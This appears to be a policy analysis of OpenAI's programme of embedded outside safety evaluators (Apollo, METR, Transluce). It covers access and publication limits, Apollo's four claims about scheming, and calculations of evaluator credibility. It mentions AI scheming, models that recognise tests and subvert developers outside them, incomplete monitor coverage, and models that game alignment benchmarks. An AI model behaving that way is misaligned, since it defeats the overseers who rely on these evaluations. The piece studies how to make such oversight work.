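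Apollo can also publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. As with an unpublished evaluation, a refusal is weaker evidence of a problem if OpenAI often has an innocent reason for it. Suppose half the statements Apollo submits are damaging, and OpenAI refuses to confirm 70 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. A refusal then raises the probability that a statement is damaging from 0.5 to 0.875. If OpenAI instead refuses to confirm 60 per cent of the harmless ones, to protect trade secrets, the probability rises only to 0.54 (own calculation).

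Transluce's terms do not oblige OpenAI to act on a finding, and accounts of the other agreements mention no such duty. If an evaluator reported a serious problem, the developer could carry on as before. Pressure to respond would have to come from the company's board, or from regulators and customers who withhold their endorsement.

### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Many safety researchers think OpenAI has not given the evaluators the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with staff matter because they "help you find your blind spots". If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

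Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, points to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement in which the company acknowledges that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October. METR had wanted evaluators of unreleased models ideally to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord.

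OpenAI could be right about the accord and still have broken Altman's promise. Mowshowitz roughly agrees, and welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it. Transluce, which has no obvious reason to understate its own access, calls that access "not comparable" to an employee's. The critics are right about the promise for now, though the agreements are pilots and later ones may go further.

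Formal access is also of little use if employees are afraid to talk to evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed some employees, two of whom link their dismissals to contacts with evaluators. OpenAI denies the link. Whoever is right, the dispute may make other employees more cautious. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection from retaliation only for evaluators, so a developer could meet that condition without protecting the employees who talk to them.

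### When the developer writes the claim

Apollo's assessment at OpenAI tests stated claims about safety. The design comes from Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published on 1 October. Scheming means that an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and Apollo concentrates on whether models try to subvert alignment and control. To continue safely, Apollo argues, a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

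1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

Requiring the developer to support its claim could reverse the usual default, in which a model passes if the evaluator finds nothing. Poor access can then leave the claim unproven instead of making a pass easier. This works only if the evaluator reports "not established" when the evidence is thin. Apollo says its reports will include the questions it could not assess.

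A small change of wording can make a claim easier to support. In its October article, Apollo asks for tests that "suggest that the model does not have a propensity for subversion". In OpenAI's version, which Mowshowitz quotes, strong tests "do not elicit subversion". A model that recognises tests could satisfy OpenAI's version and still subvert its developers outside the tests. Apollo also required in October that subversive reasoning "would be detected", whereas in November it need only be "detectable". A company whose monitors could catch the reasoning, but don't cover every use, might meet only the November version. Apollo's announcement uses the softer wording too, and the change may have been an edit not meant to weaken the claim.

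The stringency of an evaluation depends as much on its scope as on the wording of the claim being tested. A single attempt at subversion would refute the claim that models have made none, but Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If one internal session in 100,000 contains an attempt, an evaluator who would recognise it still has an 82 per cent chance of seeing none in 20,000 randomly chosen sessions. Cutting that chance to 5 per cent takes about 300,000 sessions (own calculation). Apollo's six researchers could not read that many, so they would have to rely on AI agents, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

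An evaluator can also test a stricter claim alongside the developer's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An observer who saw only the verdict on catastrophic risk would not have known this.

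The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that evaluators have much to verify yet. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game it. Apollo's four claims supply some of the missing structure, but someone must still decide which tests count as "strong".

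Before its agreement with OpenAI, the evaluator Apollo published a version of the claims to be tested, which is better than leaving the developer to draft them alone. OpenAI still has a say in which models, time periods and employees Apollo can use to test them. The two therefore share control over how stringent the evaluation is, and no regulator or customer has a part in setting it.

An open-ended investigation would depend less on the claims. Apollo Research has proposed that outsiders assess whole training runs, including intermediate versions of the model, the rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs. METR's assessment at OpenAI comes closest to this because METR sets its own priorities within the run. The assessment may find a problem that nobody thought to write a claim about.

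### What deeper access is worth

Embedding an outside evaluator in an AI company could make the evaluator more accurate but less credible. In the earlier example of a search that never raises a false alarm, the share of unsafe systems that fail becomes the share the evaluator detects multiplied by the evaluator's credibility, χ.

| Evaluator | Unsafe systems detected | Credibility χ | Unsafe systems that fail | Probability of safety after a pass |
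|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 30% | 1 | 30% | 0.59 |
| Embedded | 90% | 1 | 90% | 0.91 |
| Embedded | 90% | 0.8 | 72% | 0.78 |
| Embedded | 90% | 0.5 | 45% | 0.65 |
| Embedded | 90% | 0.3 | 27% | 0.58 |

*Own calculation: prior 0.5, every safe system passes.*

With these numbers, the embedded evaluator's pass is more convincing as long as its credibility stays above one third. If embedding raised detection only from 60 to 70 per cent, credibility would have to stay above 0.86 (own calculation). Deep access is therefore worth some loss of independence when it reveals things outsiders could never find, such as what happened during training, but an independent outsider is the better choice when that access adds little.

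Limits on publication reduce the benefit further. Suppose an embedded evaluator detects 90 per cent of unsafe systems and has a credibility of 0.8, but must leave out a quarter of the problems it finds and publish a favourable report in those cases. The probability of safety after a favourable report then falls from 0.78 to 0.68 (own calculation).

Dependence may also grow with time. Embedded staff share offices with the people whose work they judge, and an evaluator that has spent months learning one developer's systems has more to lose if that developer doesn't invite it back. Apollo has worked with OpenAI to stress-test its training methods against scheming, so it may now have to judge methods it helped to study. That experience makes Apollo better at the job but also gives observers a reason to want a second opinion. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods,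 presumably to address the risk that an assessor hopes for a job there.

OpenAI has brought in four organisations, but they mostly study different questions, so the others could easily miss a lenient judgement by one of them. Apollo and METR come closest to overlapping, because both look for misbehaviour during training. If they examined the same run and published where they disagreed, as the AI Evaluator Forum's letter recommends, observers could learn something about the evaluators as well as the model.
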